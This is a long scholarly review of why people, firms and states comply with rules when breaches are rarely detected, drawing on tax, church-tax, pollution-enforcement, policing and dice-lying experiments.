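The American psychologist Tom Tyler developed the best-known version of the argument. For Tyler, an authority is legitimate if people trust it and feel obliged to obey it. This resembles Hart's internal point of view, but the attitude is towards the police, the courts or the government, so it can extend to rules that people dislike or have never thought about. Tyler holds that legitimacy comes largely from fair procedure, in which officials let people give their side of the story, apply the rules neutrally, treat people with respect and show that they mean well.

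Tyler's *Why People Obey the Law* (1990) draws on telephone interviews with 1,575 people in Chicago in 1984 and second interviews with a random 804 of them a year later. Interviewers asked people what they thought of the local police and courts, what dealings they had with them, and how far they obeyed the law. The second round let Tyler examine whether changes in attitudes accompanied changes in behaviour. People who considered the authorities legitimate complied more. Respondents cared less about winning their cases than about dealing with honest, neutral officials who heard them out. In *Obeying the Law in America*, Tyler explains that he compared perceived risk with legitimacy and personal morality, and that legitimacy and morality both influenced compliance.

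These findings rest on what people told interviewers. Someone who often breaks the law may come to resent the police, so the association could run from conduct to attitudes. In *Procedural justice and legal compliance*, Nagin and Telep looked at newer studies and still saw no good evidence that the link is causal. But the systematic review *Procedural justice and police legitimacy* pooled trials and other studies of police efforts to build legitimacy, and found significant improvements in several outcomes, including compliance and cooperation. It found no significant effect on legitimacy itself, so the interventions may have worked by some route other than the one in Tyler's theory.

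### Laws that inform and coordinate

A law might also change conduct even if nobody respects the authority behind it. The American legal scholars Cass Sunstein and Richard McAdams developed this idea, known as the expressive theory of law. Sunstein emphasised that a law can shift social norms, for example by making smoking near other people seem inconsiderate. McAdams described how a law can work through beliefs alone. A smoking ban suggests that legislators have evidence of harm and that most people disapprove of smoking, so smokers expect to lose esteem. Where people mainly want to do what others do, a law can also make one equilibrium the obvious one to expect, much as in Basu's theory.

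For a long time the evidence was anecdotal. Dog owners in Berkeley, California, apparently began cleaning up after their dogs once a law required it, though the city hardly enforced it. Funk (2004), in *Is there an expressive function of Law?*, found a better test in Switzerland. In 1951, five cantons fined citizens who didn't vote, usually one franc, which was less than a dollar. Four later abolished the duty to vote and the fine, at different times. Funk compared turnout across cantons in national parliamentary elections from 1951 to 1999, using 316 observations and controlling for lasting differences between cantons, national trends, and factors such as age and unemployment. Abolition lowered average turnout by six to ten percentage points, depending on whether the analysis gave more weight to larger cantons.

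One franc seems too little to explain this. To check whether such small incentives sway voters, Funk also examined the introduction of postal voting, which saved them a trip to the polls. It had no significant effect on turnout. But postal voting also makes it harder for neighbours to notice who hasn't voted. That may have offset the convenience, which weakens the check.

The average also hides large differences between cantons. The strongest evidence comes from one canton, Aargau, where about 80% of citizens had been voting and turnout fell by 16 to 18 percentage points. In Zurich, turnout didn't change significantly. Zurich had raised its fine to ten francs, and Funk suggests that people there may have felt they were paying for the right to stay at home. In St. Gallen, turnout had dropped sharply before the duty ended, and the effect disappears once the analysis allows for each canton's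 trend, although there were few changes in the law to measure.

Swiss officials also knew exactly who had not voted, and either billed them once a year or added the fine to their taxes. Funk acknowledges that this reminded people of their duty. The fine was tiny but almost certain, unlike the penalties for rarely detected breaches, which may be large but are almost never imposed. A German experiment with an unenforced church tax gives more direct evidence about such breaches.

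Laboratory evidence suggests that expressive effects are weakest where cheating pays. *Expressive Law* reports an experiment that simulated a law by attaching a probabilistic penalty to one of the choices in a game. Announcing the penalty moved players to the better equilibrium in a coordination game, but had no effect in a prisoner's dilemma, where each player gains by defecting whatever the other does. Lane and Nosenzo (2019), in *Law and Norms*, measured what about 800 people in Britain and China regarded as socially acceptable in situations where the law sets a threshold. The law often influenced these norms, and some evidence suggested a stronger influence where breaches were more likely to be deliberate and accurately measurable. According to Carbonara, Parisi and von Wangenheim (2010), in *Inexpressive Law*, a new law may have no expressive effect if it conflicts with entrenched norms.

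### Complying as long as others do

The political scientist Margaret Levi described paying taxes as quasi-voluntary compliance. It is voluntary because people choose to pay, but only "quasi" because the state can punish those who don't. Taxpayers are in something like a prisoner's dilemma, and they pay as long as they believe that the government keeps its side of the bargain and that other citizens pay too. *Conceptualizing Legitimacy* (Levi, Sacks and Tyler, 2009) applies the idea to military enlistment as well as taxes.

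Both beliefs matter because evasion leaves honest taxpayers with a larger share of the burden, as *Voluntary tax compliance* notes. MIT's *How government accountability and responsiveness affect tax payment* provides some experimental support for the part about government. It reports that participants in a tax-paying experiment in China were more likely to pay if officials were monitoring and punishing corruption in government.

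On this view, monitoring mainly reassures people who are already willing to comply. Suppose 100 farmers share an irrigation canal. Twenty always keep to their share. Another 65 do so as long as they believe at least 80 farmers comply, and the other 15 take extra whenever they can get away with it. If everyone expects at least 80 to comply, 85 do, and the expectation is correct. But if a rumour spreads that only 70 are complying, the 65 stop complying and only 20 still keep to their share.

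In Becker's model, a guard on the canal is meant to deter the 15, whereas in Levi's he could save the system without catching any of them, by giving the 65 good grounds for confidence. For that he needs only a reliable estimate of how many farmers take extra water, and a water gauge might be enough. Deterrence also requires identifying those farmers, which is often harder.

Ostrom took up Levi's idea in *Governing the Commons* (1990), which compares fisheries, forests, pastures and irrigation systems managed by the people who use them. Arrangements that had lasted for generations almost always had monitors, who were either users themselves or answerable to the users. Often the rules made monitoring easy. In irrigation systems around Valencia in Spain, farmers took water in turn, so the next farmer in line had good reason to wait by the canal and check that his neighbour stopped on time. Fishers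 at Alanya in Turkey rotated among named fishing spots, so anyone who took a good spot out of turn would meet the fisher whose day it was.

Other communities rewarded their monitors for catching rule-breakers. In the Swiss village of Törbel, which held forests and alpine pastures in common, an official who fined people for grazing too many cows could keep half the money. Some Japanese villages employed detectives to patrol their common forests and meadows, and let them demand cash and sake from offenders.

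Users generally set low penalties for a first offence and higher ones for repeated or serious offences, a practice Ostrom called graduated sanctions. A small fine shows an offender that others have noticed, without driving away someone who was careless or desperate. It also shows everyone else that people are still enforcing the rule.

Ostrom's cases are better evidence for mild punishment than for light monitoring. The users could see one another's boats, cows and canal gates, so anyone who broke a rule ran a real risk of discovery. Her cases therefore offer little guidance on what happens when nobody can see a breach. McGinnis's *Updated Guide to IAD and the Language of the Ostrom Workshop* (2020), which explains the approach Ostrom helped to found, treats monitoring and sanctions as particularly important in any form of governance, because some people will exploit whatever arrangement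 exists.

### The dispute about treaties

Governments have no police force above them, but they seem to keep most of their treaties. In *On Compliance*, Chayes and Chayes (1993) assume that states generally tend to comply. They don't think anyone can prove this, because there is no sensible way to count kept promises. Iraq invaded Iran and Kuwait, for example, but never Turkey, Jordan or Saudi Arabia, and it is unclear how to score that. They still find the assumption plausible. Officials can't keep recalculating the costs and benefits of every obligation, so they follow the established rule. States needn't sign treaties that go against their interests, and governments generally feel obliged to do what they have agreed to do.

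Chayes and Chayes attribute most breaches to ambiguous wording, lack of capacity, or the time it takes to change an economy. Four years after governments signed the Montreal Protocol on ozone-depleting chemicals, only about half of the member states had fully met its reporting requirements. Most of the others were developing countries that needed technical help to do so. Chayes and Chayes recommend managing the problem through clearer rules, assistance, negotiation and more openness about what each state is doing. They consider some deviation acceptable, as it is with speeding on American highways.

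A government that lacks the capacity to stop smuggling may be acting in good faith, but its failure can conceal deliberate cheating by the smugglers. Chayes and Chayes mention that Iraq's nuclear weapons programme obtained supplies from the United States and West Germany, whose governments were presumably among the most willing and able to control such exports.

Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the Good News about Compliance Good News for Cooperation?*, accept that compliance is high and that enforcement is rare. They deny that this shows enforcement to be unimportant. Their argument runs as follows:

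1. States choose which treaties to make, and rarely spend years negotiating one that they expect the parties to keep violating.
2. If strong enforcement is unavailable, they will therefore tend to choose treaties that parties have little reason to break.
3. These are mostly treaties that require little change from what states would have done anyway.
4. High compliance with such treaties is to be expected, and reveals little about how states would treat a more demanding one.

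They compare this to a school board member who wants to know whether cutting rehearsals by 75% has harmed the district's orchestras. She attends concerts, counts the mistakes, and finds no more of them than in a district that made no cuts. But the orchestras with fewer rehearsals may have switched to easier music.

Downs and colleagues define a treaty's "depth of cooperation" as how far it requires states to depart from what they would have done without it. States can comply perfectly with a shallow treaty that barely changes what they do. Downs and colleagues model two states that would each set tariffs of 100% without an agreement. As the agreed tariff cut gets deeper, the temptation to cheat grows faster than the benefit of the treaty. A 5% cut is stable if each state would respond to cheating by abandoning the treaty for two periods, but even permanent retaliation can't sustain a cut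 deeper than about 37%. These figures depend on the payoffs they chose, but the pattern is more general.

The historical evidence from Downs and colleagues is mixed. The SALT I agreement of 1972 froze the number of American and Soviet land-based missile launchers but let both sides improve their missiles. In the 1990s, world trade rules became more demanding and retaliation against violators became easier. But later arms treaties made deep cuts without provisions for enforcement. Downs and colleagues reply that the collapse of the Soviet bloc makes it hard to know what would have happened without those treaties. That is reasonable, but the same uncertainty affects their estimates of how shallow other treaties were.

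Both sides cite oil tankers as evidence for their view. From 1954 to 1978, international rules limited how much oil a tanker could discharge at sea, and discharges were many times the legal limit. Governments then required tankers to have separate ballast tanks, and compliance became almost perfect, even though the tanks were costly and reduced the space for cargo. Chayes and Chayes's side credits better rule design and openness. Downs and colleagues point out that ports could now detain a ship without the right certificate, which cost its operator about $20,000 a day. Both explanations are probably right. An inspector can check for the tanks more easily than he can find out what a ship did in mid-ocean, and the threat of detention gave owners a reason to install them.

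The selection argument shows that high compliance is weak evidence that enforcement is unnecessary, but it doesn't show that demanding treaties fail without enforcement. Chayes and Chayes had already noted that states may settle for a looser treaty when they doubt that others will comply, but they thought a loose treaty could be a first step toward a stricter one. The ozone convention of 1985, for example, contained no substantive obligations. In 1987 the parties adopted a protocol that committed them to halve their use of the main ozone-depleting chemicals, and in 1990 they agreed to phase them out. Downs and colleagues answer that most of the reductions came before the protocol was ratified, and cite research suggesting that polluters were prepared to make them anyway.

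Selection also weakens some of the evidence from inside states. The Swiss duty to vote was easy to meet because voting takes little time, and the commons that lasted for generations may have been the easiest to govern.

### A large gain and little chance of discovery

Suppose breaking a rule is worth 100, the penalty is 1,000, and the chance of incurring it is 1%. The expected penalty is 10, so economists would expect anyone who values their scruples at less than 90 to break the rule.

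Tyler would expect many people to comply anyway if they had a fair say in the rule and trusted the authority behind it. But Tyler and Mentovich observe that legitimacy is more contested when a law forbids something people benefit from and don't consider wrong, and many demanding rules do that. McAdams's theory gives less reason to expect compliance, because the law can't coordinate people who gain by cheating whatever others do, and the fear of losing esteem is weak if nobody will find out. The law can still inform people that the conduct is harmful, but that helps only if they care about the harm.

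Levi and Ostrom would expect compliance to be high at first and then to depend on what people could learn about one another's behaviour. If nobody can observe even the overall level of breaches, suspicion of cheating may be enough to make willing participants stop complying. Chayes and Chayes would expect most failures to come from confusion or incapacity, if the rule came out of serious negotiation. They don't rule out deliberate breaches, and they expect states to insist on stricter compliance where security is at stake. Under an agreement such as the Biological Weapons Convention, a single secret programme could matter more than the compliance of all the other parties.

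Downs and colleagues would expect states to reject such a rule, dilute it, or sign it and cheat, unless the punishment were heavy enough to offset the small chance of discovery. In the example, the penalty would have to exceed 10,000.

The predictions differ most if the authorities quietly stop looking for breaches. An economist would expect cheating to rise as soon as people who would gain from it realise they won't be caught. Tyler would expect little change among people who accept the rule, and Levi would expect them to keep complying until they began to doubt that others were complying too.

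## How much compliance remains when few breaches are caught

Tax is a good place to test these predictions, because tax agencies publish how often they audit people and use random audits to estimate how much people evade. The economists Allingham and Sandmo applied Becker's reasoning to it in *Income Tax Evasion* (1972). Their taxpayer decides how much income to declare, given a chance p that an audit will reveal the rest. In a common version of the model, an evader who gets caught repays each dollar of evaded tax plus a penalty of f. Evading a dollar then pays on average when

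p × (1 + f) < 1

In the United States, the penalty for civil tax fraud is 75% of the unpaid tax, so evading some tax is profitable on average whenever the chance of an audit is below about 57%. A taxpayer who dislikes risk evades less, but still evades some tax.

Actual audit rates are far below 57%. By the end of September 2025 the US tax agency, the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), had examined 0.36% of the individual returns filed for the tax years 2015 to 2023, according to the website Big Ideas for Small Business. At that rate, the expected cost of evading a dollar is about 0.6 cents. An earlier edition of the IRS's *Compliance presence* gives a rate of 0.60% for 2010 to 2018. People with very high incomes are audited more often. The current edition gives a rate of 6.6% for those who reported at least $10 million for 2021, but only 0.9% for those between $1 million and $5 million.

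Audit rates are likely to fall further. The Journal of Accountancy's *IRS enforcement activity fell despite record tax collections* reports that the IRS started 30% fewer audits of individuals in fiscal 2025 than the year before, partly because of staff cuts. Officials in the division for small businesses and the self-employed told the Treasury's inspector general that they had paused new audits from March 2025 until the end of the fiscal year (Taxgirl, 2026).

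The IRS projects that taxpayers paid 85.0% of the tax they owed for 2022 voluntarily and on time, although under the simple model hardly anyone would have paid in full.

### Why a low audit rate can go with near-certain detection

The audit rate, which is the share of returns that officials examine, differs from the probability of detecting a particular breach. For most kinds of income, officials can notice missing amounts without an audit. US employers report each worker's wages to the IRS, banks report interest, and software compares these reports with tax returns. In fiscal 2025, the IRS closed 987,460 cases that arose from such mismatches, almost twice its 497,621 audits. In another 592,773 cases, it used third-party reports to assess people who had filed no return.

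A taxpayer's chance of being caught can differ greatly between types of income, even when her chance of being audited is the same. An employee might earn $60,000 in wages and another $5,000 in cash by repairing bicycles at weekends. If she leaves the wages off her tax return, the IRS will almost certainly find out from her employer's report. It has no such report for the cash, and even an auditor might miss it.

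The IRS's *Tax Gap Estimates for Tax Years 2014–2016* (2022) put misreporting at 1% for wages and 55% for the income of nonfarm sole proprietors, about whom third parties report little or nothing. Third-party reporting doesn't account for the whole difference, because employers also withhold tax from wages. Sole proprietors may also differ from employees in other ways, such as their willingness to take risks.

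Third-party reporting works partly because the two sides of a payment have different interests. An employer usually wants to declare wages because they reduce its taxable profit. A household that pays cash for a bicycle repair has no such reason to report the payment. If an employer and a worker agree to keep wages off the books, there is no report, and the evasion is less likely to be detected.

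A Danish experiment, reported in *Unwilling or Unable to Cheat* (Kleven, Knudsen and colleagues, 2011), separated the effect of detection from differences between people. It covered a representative sample of more than 40,000 income tax filers. The tax authorities thoroughly audited a random half and did not audit the other half. The following year, they sent letters threatening an audit to randomly chosen people in both halves.

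The first round of audits found almost no evasion on income that third parties had reported, but substantial evasion on income that taxpayers reported themselves. Total evasion was modest because third parties report most Danish income. Both the earlier audits and the threatening letters changed how much self-reported income people declared, but neither affected income reported by third parties. An economist would expect this, because an audit threat deters evasion only where the authorities don't already have the figures. The high compliance of Danish wage earners is therefore poor evidence that Danes are unusually honest.

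### A tax that nobody checked

Researchers need a tax that nobody enforces and an independent record of what each person owes to find out how many people would pay with no risk of detection. Dwenger, Kleven and colleagues (2014), in *Extrinsic and Intrinsic Motivations for Tax Compliance*, found both in Bavaria, where the Protestant church levies a legally compulsory local tax on its members. The tax rises with income from €5 to €100 a year. Each May the church asks members to work out what they owe and pay it. The church may legally check their figures against state tax records, which would expose every underpayment, but it had never done so.

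The researchers linked the two sets of records and randomly varied the letters that almost 40,000 people received in 2012. The people who got the usual letter paid as follows:

| Payment | Share of people |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 73% |
| Something, but less than they owed | 6% |
| Exactly what they owed | 12% |
| More than they owed | 9% |

So about 21% met their obligation without any enforcement. They might have paid only because they overestimated the risk of being caught, so one version of the letter stated that nobody would verify members' figures. This didn't significantly change the number who paid in full, though people who had underpaid the year before paid slightly less.

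Dwenger and colleagues found a sharp spike in payments at exactly the sum each person owed, whereas generosity alone would spread payments over many amounts. They attribute the spike to a sense of duty to comply. They also note that large fundraising campaigns usually get a response from only 2% to 5% of the people they contact. The comparison is rough, because church members presumably care more about their church than the average recipient of a charity letter cares about the charity. Still, it suggests that the legal obligation brought in money without detection, which would give the rule some practical force.

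Other letters announced that the church would check 10%, 20% or 50% of members. Together, these letters reduced the ratio of people who underpaid to people who paid exactly by about 24%, compared with the letter that ruled out checks. The three probabilities had similar effects, so people may have reacted to the threat of a check and ignored how likely it was. Among those who had underpaid before, the average shortfall decreased by less than 3%, and most of them still paid nothing.

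The letters mentioned no penalty and the church imposed none, which helps explain why the response to a 50% chance of a check looks weak. If an evader who is caught pays only what he already owed, f is zero, and evasion saves money on average at any detection probability below 100%. People who responded must have expected some further consequence. Others may have doubted that the church would start checking, since it had never checked anyone before.

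A more specific threat worked better. In one letter, the church said it would check half of those who paid €10 or less and nobody who paid more. Many people then paid just over €10, the cheapest way to avoid a check. They understood what would trigger a check, though they may have cared little about what they actually owed.

Clearer information reduced underpayment even without any mention of audits. A shorter letter that put the deadline and rates on the front page and made the legal duty prominent cut the ratio of underpayers to exact payers by about 29%. This supports Chayes and Chayes's view that some breaches come from confusion rather than a decision to cheat. Appeals to morality had little effect, and neither did telling people that those who paid had given €31 on average.

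Audit threats did not significantly change payments by people who already paid in full. Tyler and Mentovich had warned that surveillance can weaken people's own reasons for complying, but there was no sign of that effect here, at least in the year the letters were sent. Offering rewards was riskier. When the church promised payers a chance of a cash prize or public thanks in a newspaper, people who had previously overpaid gave more, while those who had underpaid gave even less, perhaps because a reward made the tax look voluntary.

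### Why polluters comply

In *Enforcement Leverage When Penalties Are Restricted* (1988), the economist Winston Harrington described a similar puzzle about pollution in the United States. Inspectors seldom visited most plants, and the authorities rarely fined the violators they found, yet most plants were thought to comply most of the time. Other economists named this the Harrington paradox.

Harrington's explanation was that regulators treat firms differently according to their record. They put firms with a clean record in one group and known violators in another, which they inspect more often and threaten with fines. A firm in the first group moves to the second if it is caught violating, and it has to pass inspections to get back.

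Suppose that compliance costs a firm 100 a month. Inspectors visit firms in the good group in 4% of months, and move violators to the bad group without fining them. They visit firms in the bad group in 10% of months and fine violators 750, so the expected fine is 75 a month. One in five clean inspections gets a firm back into the good group. A patient firm has three main options:

| Strategy | Average monthly cost | Share of months in compliance |
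|---|---|---|
| Always comply | 100 | 100% |
| Always violate | 75 | 0% |
| Violate in the good group, comply in the bad group | 67 | 67% |

The third option, violating in the good group and complying in the bad one, costs the firm least. On average the firm violates for 25 months in the good group before an inspector catches it, then complies for 50 months in the bad group before it gets out. It therefore complies two thirds of the time, although an inspector comes only about once a year and it is never fined. If inspectors visited every firm equally often, in 8% of months, the expected fine would be 60, too low to make any firm comply. Firms in the bad group comply despite the low fine because complying can get them back into the good group.

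Harrington's scheme can't explain near-perfect compliance, though. If firms in this example had to comply more than 75% of the time, always violating would be cheaper.

Other economists explain the paradox by looking at what regulators want from firms. Heyes and Rickman (1999), in *Regulatory Dealing*, suggest that a regulator that deals with the same firm on several matters may overlook some breaches in return for compliance elsewhere. In *Truth or Consequences* (1999), Livernois and McKenna consider firms that must report their own emissions. Low fines make these firms more willing to admit a violation, and the regulator can then order them to stop the violation.

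Compliance may be less puzzling than Harrington thought. Nyborg and Telle (2006), in *Firms' Compliance to Environmental Regulation*, examined Norwegian enforcement records and found that minor violations were common and largely unpunished. Serious violations were less common, and firms that committed them faced a credible threat of harsh sanctions. Compliance will therefore look high if inspectors count only serious violations, and low if they also count minor ones such as missing paperwork. Economists would expect this pattern, since firms have more reason to comply when the threat of punishment is credible.

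A fine can also deter many firms besides the one that pays it. In *Regulator Reputation, Enforcement, and Environmental Compliance* (2005), Shimshack and Ward studied water pollution from American pulp and paper mills and estimated that one additional fine reduced violations across a state by about two thirds in the following year. Other mills responded almost as strongly as the fined one, apparently because they revised their opinion of the regulator. Sanctions without a fine had no detectable effect. A small number of fines can therefore deter strongly, as long as firms hear about them.

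Evidence from two countries supports Harrington's idea that regulators concentrate on likely offenders. In *Escalation of Scrutiny* (2020), Blundell, Gowrisankaran and Langer modelled enforcement of the US Clean Air Act, under which repeat offenders face more inspections and higher fines. They estimated that ending this escalation while keeping total fines constant would increase the damage from pollution by 164%. This is a prediction of how plants would respond, not a measured effect of a policy change.

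*The Value of Regulatory Discretion* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2018) reports an experiment with the environmental regulator in the Indian state of Gujarat. The regulator inspected some plants, chosen at random, more often than others, and they complied only slightly more. The researchers think this is because inspectors already knew roughly where to look. Half of all plants could expect less than one visit a year, while those likely to be the dirtiest could expect as many as ten. The researchers estimated that inspections chosen by the regulator reduced pollution three times as much as the same number of random ones. An average inspection rate, like an average audit rate, can therefore be misleading.

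Many American air quality monitors ran only one day in six, on a schedule published in advance, so polluters knew when nobody was measuring. *Unwatched Pollution* (Zou, 2021) used satellite data to show that the air near these monitors was about 1.6% dirtier on unmonitored days, with a larger difference where an area risked breaching the federal standard. This is clear evidence of strategic behaviour, but the average difference is small. Much pollution control depends on equipment and fuels that a plant can't easily change from one day to the next, so monitoring on some days can also improve the air on others.

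### Certainty and severity in crime

In *Deterrence in the Twenty-First Century* (2013), the criminologist Nagin concluded that the certainty of being caught deters crime more effectively than the severity of the penalty. But he found good evidence only about the chance of arrest, not about the chance of being convicted and punished afterwards.

Even that evidence is seldom about the chance of arrest, because most studies measure how many police there are or where they are posted. After a terrorist attack on a Jewish centre in Buenos Aires in 1994, the government posted guards at Jewish and Muslim institutions across the city. *Do Police Reduce Crime?* (Di Tella and Schargrodsky, 2004) found about 75% fewer car thefts on the guarded blocks than on unguarded ones, but little or no effect a block or two away. A thief who sees an officer beside a car doesn't steal it. Nagin calls this the sentinel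 role of the police and distinguishes it from their role in arresting people after a crime.

Reviews of police patrols support the same conclusion. *Hot Spots Policing of Small Geographic Areas Effects on Crime* (Braga, Turchan and colleagues, 2019) reviewed 78 tests of policing concentrated on small, high-crime areas, and 62 of them reported reductions in crime. This is good evidence that visible police prevent crime, but much weaker evidence about offences that no patrol could see, such as fraud, where raising the chance of detection means tracing a breach afterwards.

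Longer sentences seem to have less effect. Young offenders in Florida face much harsher punishment from the day they turn 18, but Lee and McCrary found in *The Deterrence Effect of Prison* (2017) that offending dropped by only about 2% at that age. Petrich, Pratt and colleagues combined 116 studies in *Custodial Sanctions and Reoffending* (2021) and found that custody did not reduce reoffending compared with punishment in the community, and may have increased it slightly. Because those studies covered people already punished, they offer little evidence on whether prison deters everyone else.

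Quick, near-certain penalties sometimes fail too. A programme in Hawaii gave people on probation frequent drug tests and jailed them for a few days each time they failed one. In a randomised trial, 21% of them were arrested again within a year, compared with 47% of those on ordinary probation. When researchers repeated the trial with more than 1,500 people in four other states, they found no significant overall reduction in arrests. Addiction may leave some offenders unable to respond to the threat of jail.

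Becker's theory is consistent with these results if offenders like risk, don't know what the penalty is, or heavily discount distant punishments. In any of these cases, a government that spends less on detection and threatens heavy penalties instead will get less compliance than the formula implies.

### Who complies without detection

The church tax gives the cleanest estimate of compliance with no detection at all. About a fifth of people complied fully, and a little over a quarter paid something. The economists' model implies that nobody should have paid, which fits the nearly three quarters who paid nothing but, as Tyler can point out, not the rest. The economists' account is right about some people and Tyler's is right about others, so it is a mistake to ask whether people in general obey from fear or from duty.

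Detection increases compliance more the closer it comes to certainty. American employees, whose employers report their wages, hide 1% of them, while sole proprietors hide more than half of their income. The gap gives a rough idea of how much reporting and withholding together increase compliance. When the Bavarian church announced random checks without stating a penalty, the effect was far smaller. Some people who had paid nothing began to pay exactly what they owed, and those who already paid in full continued to do so.

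Levi's theory is harder to judge on this evidence. Her conditional cooperators need to know whether others comply, and the church published nothing about that. Telling members what the average payer gave did not test the theory either, because it left out how many people paid. Low compliance in Bavaria might reflect selfishness, or a long decline in which willing payers stopped after noticing or guessing that few others were paying. The data begin in 2008, long after any such decline would have ended.

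A better study would start with a rule that most people still follow and track their compliance for several years as detection changes. For example, a tax agency could randomly divide trades that deal mainly in cash into four groups. It would continue ordinary audits in the first group, openly suspend them in the second and third, and secretly suspend them in the fourth. For the third group, it would also publish reliable figures on how many people in the trade still paid. Researchers would need an independent measure of true income, such as bank records that the agency had promised not to use against anybody.

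The second group would test the predictions of economists, Tyler and Levi about what happens when enforcement stops. If Levi is right, good news about other taxpayers should halt any decline in the third group, and bad news should speed it up. The fourth group would show how long a reputation for enforcement lasts after enforcement ends. Few governments would agree to such an experiment, and openly suspending audits might itself suggest that the government no longer cared about evasion. But budget cuts create rough versions of the experiment, and the recent drop in American audits may prove to be one.

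### Larger gains, firms and states

Nobody in Bavaria could save more than €100 a year by cheating. A member who valued doing her duty at €150 would pay €100, but might not pay €10,000. In Hindriks's formula, a rule gets weaker as the temptation to break it grows, unless people also give the norm more weight. Somewhat reassuringly, Kleven and colleagues found in the Danish study that higher marginal tax rates increased evasion only slightly. But those rates differed only modestly, while the gain from breaking some rules is thousands of times larger than the gain from breaking others.

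Firms are harder to catch than individual taxpayers in some ways and easier in others. They can pay lawyers and engineers to work out what an inspector can see. Volkswagen installed software in about 11 million diesel cars that recognised an official emissions test and reduced pollution properly only during the test. But a large firm usually has to rely on many employees to keep a breach secret, and any of them may refuse to take part or tell the authorities. Volkswagen's scheme still lasted for years, until outside researchers measured the exhaust of cars on the road.

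The pollution studies are therefore a better guide to how firms behave than the church tax is. They show firms responding to fines, to their place on a list of offenders and to the monitoring schedule. They contain no clear case of firms complying at high cost with no prospect of detection, which may be partly because a regulator who can't detect breaches has no data for researchers to study.

There is even less evidence about states, because researchers cannot randomly assign inspections to governments and have few cases to compare. The Biological Weapons Convention provided for no routine inspections. After joining it in 1975, the Soviet Union secretly ran a weapons programme that employed tens of thousands of people. Most other members appear to have complied, but many of them had little use for such weapons anyway.

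## Whether hidden breaches weaken a rule

A rule might weaken because people break it, or only because they learn that others have broken it. If only knowledge of breaches weakens the rule, exposing them could do harm. While the Soviet biological weapons programme stayed secret, for example, no other government could treat it as a precedent or an excuse.

The German sociologist Heinrich Popitz argued in his 1968 essay *Über die Präventivwirkung des Nichtwissens* ("On the Preventive Effect of Not Knowing") that ignorance protects norms. Opp's *The Beneficial and Unintended Consequences of False Beliefs about Norm Violation* describes the situation Popitz had in mind. People accept a useful norm, punishment is rare, and everybody believes that breaches are rare too. Then credible evidence appears that breaches are common. Popitz expected people to follow the norm less and to care less about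 it. He wrote that a society that uncovered every deviation would ruin the *Geltung* of its norms. The word translates as "validity", but he meant the hold that norms have on people, not their membership in a legal system.

Popitz also argued, in a sentence quoted by Blog der Republik, that punishment stays effective only as long as the majority don't get what they deserve. An authority that knew of every breach would have to punish a large part of the population or openly let people off. Punishing that many people is expensive, and a penalty that nearly everyone has received carries little shame.

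The argument about norms assumes that people underestimate how common breaches are. Someone who thinks everybody cheats on their taxes might find the true figure reassuring. Opp raises a different objection. He accepts that news of widespread fare-dodging would weaken the norm of paying, but he thinks the revelations in 2009 and 2010 about sexual abuse by clergy strengthened the norm against abusing children. He attributes the difference to how useful each norm is. Widespread jaywalking may lead people to think the rule against it is pointless, but nobody concludes that about the rule against child abuse. Opp offers these cases as illustrations and has no measurements of either effect.

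### Telling people how many others lie

*Lifting the veil of ignorance* (Diekmann, Przepiorka and Rauhut, 2015) tested Popitz's idea with dice. Each of 466 participants rolled a die in private and reported the result. Reports of one to five earned that number of Swiss francs, and a six earned nothing, so honest reports would average 2.50 francs. Nobody could identify a liar, but an excess of fives showed that some people were lying. Before a second throw, some participants saw the distribution of reports from an earlier experiment, others saw the distribution from their own group of 14 to 16 people, and a control group saw neither.

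The researchers' slides, *„The Preventive Effect of Ignorance“ on the Compliance with Social Norms*, report that between the two throws the average claim rose by about 0.25 francs among people who had seen the earlier experiment's results and by 0.27 among those who had seen their own group's. In the control group it fell by 0.23. The gap of about half a franc is statistically significant, but nearly half of it comes from the fall in the control group, which Popitz's theory doesn't predict. The estimates imply that 35% of first reports were fives, compared with the 17% or so expected from a fair die. On the second throw, the implied share was 44% among people who had seen their own group's results and 34% in the control group.

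The researchers could not punish anyone, so the extra lying can't have come from a lower estimate of the risk of punishment. Outside the laboratory, people who hear about undetected breaches usually also learn that they are likely to get away with one.

In a follow-up, Rauhut (2013), in *Beliefs about Lying and Spreading of Dishonesty*, also asked people to guess what the others in their group had reported, and paid them for accuracy. His 240 participants threw the die twelve times in each of four paid rounds. One third made guesses and then saw their group's reports, one third only guessed, and one third did neither. From the excess of fives in the last three rounds, he estimated the share of liars:

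| | People who guessed too low | People who guessed too high |
|---|---|---|
| Not told about the others | 12.7% | 56.3% |
| Told about the others | 25.6% | 21.8% |

In Rauhut's experiment, information about others' claims roughly doubled lying among participants who had underestimated the average claim and more than halved it among those who had overestimated it. Between 70% and 73% had underestimated it at the outset, so Popitz was right about what most people believe. The overall effect was still small and not statistically significant, because the minority who had overestimated reacted more strongly. If three quarters of a population guess too low, the lying rates in the two groups imply about 24% liars without information and 25% with it. If only half guess too low, information reduces the share from about 35% to 24%.

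The contrast may be less sharp than it looks, because Rauhut regrouped people each round by their latest guess, and seeing the true figures changes people's guesses. Someone who still guessed too high after seeing those figures may differ in other ways from someone who guessed too high without seeing them. Rauhut warns that he couldn't assign beliefs at random.

A much larger online study, *Why people follow rules* (Gächter, Molleman and Nosenzo, 2025), did assign information at random. Participants moved a circle across a screen under a stated rule to wait at a red light. Most waited, although waiting cost them about half their earnings and benefited nobody else. Among people who repeated the task alone, 77% waited, compared with 55% of those who could see six others on the screen all jump the light. In groups of two or more, a single rule-breaker reduced compliance by about eight percentage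 points.

Watching others who all obeyed increased compliance only slightly, and the increase wasn't statistically significant. This suggests that publishing favourable figures may do little to strengthen a rule. People asked to predict behaviour in the basic task had expected only about 60% to wait, so full compliance should have been better than participants expected. Rauhut found no such asymmetry.

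### Breaches that anyone can see

The "broken windows" theory holds that visible signs of disorder, such as graffiti and litter, encourage further disorder and petty crime. Keizer, Lindenberg and Steg (2008) tested it in the Dutch city of Groningen in *The Spreading of Disorder*. They attached flyers to bicycles parked in an alley with no bins, next to a sign forbidding graffiti. 33% of the cyclists littered when the walls were clean, compared with 69% when graffiti covered the walls. In another experiment, a sign on a fence directed drivers to take a 200-metre detour to their cars. Only 27% squeezed through a gap in the fence when four bicycles stood near the fence, but 82% did when the bicycles were locked to it, which a second sign forbade.

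Keizer and colleagues conclude that seeing one rule broken makes people care less about acting properly in general, so they break other rules too. Hearing a breach can apparently have the same effect. The Los Angeles Times (2008) reported that littering near a train station rose from 52% to 80% when passers-by could hear illegal fireworks.

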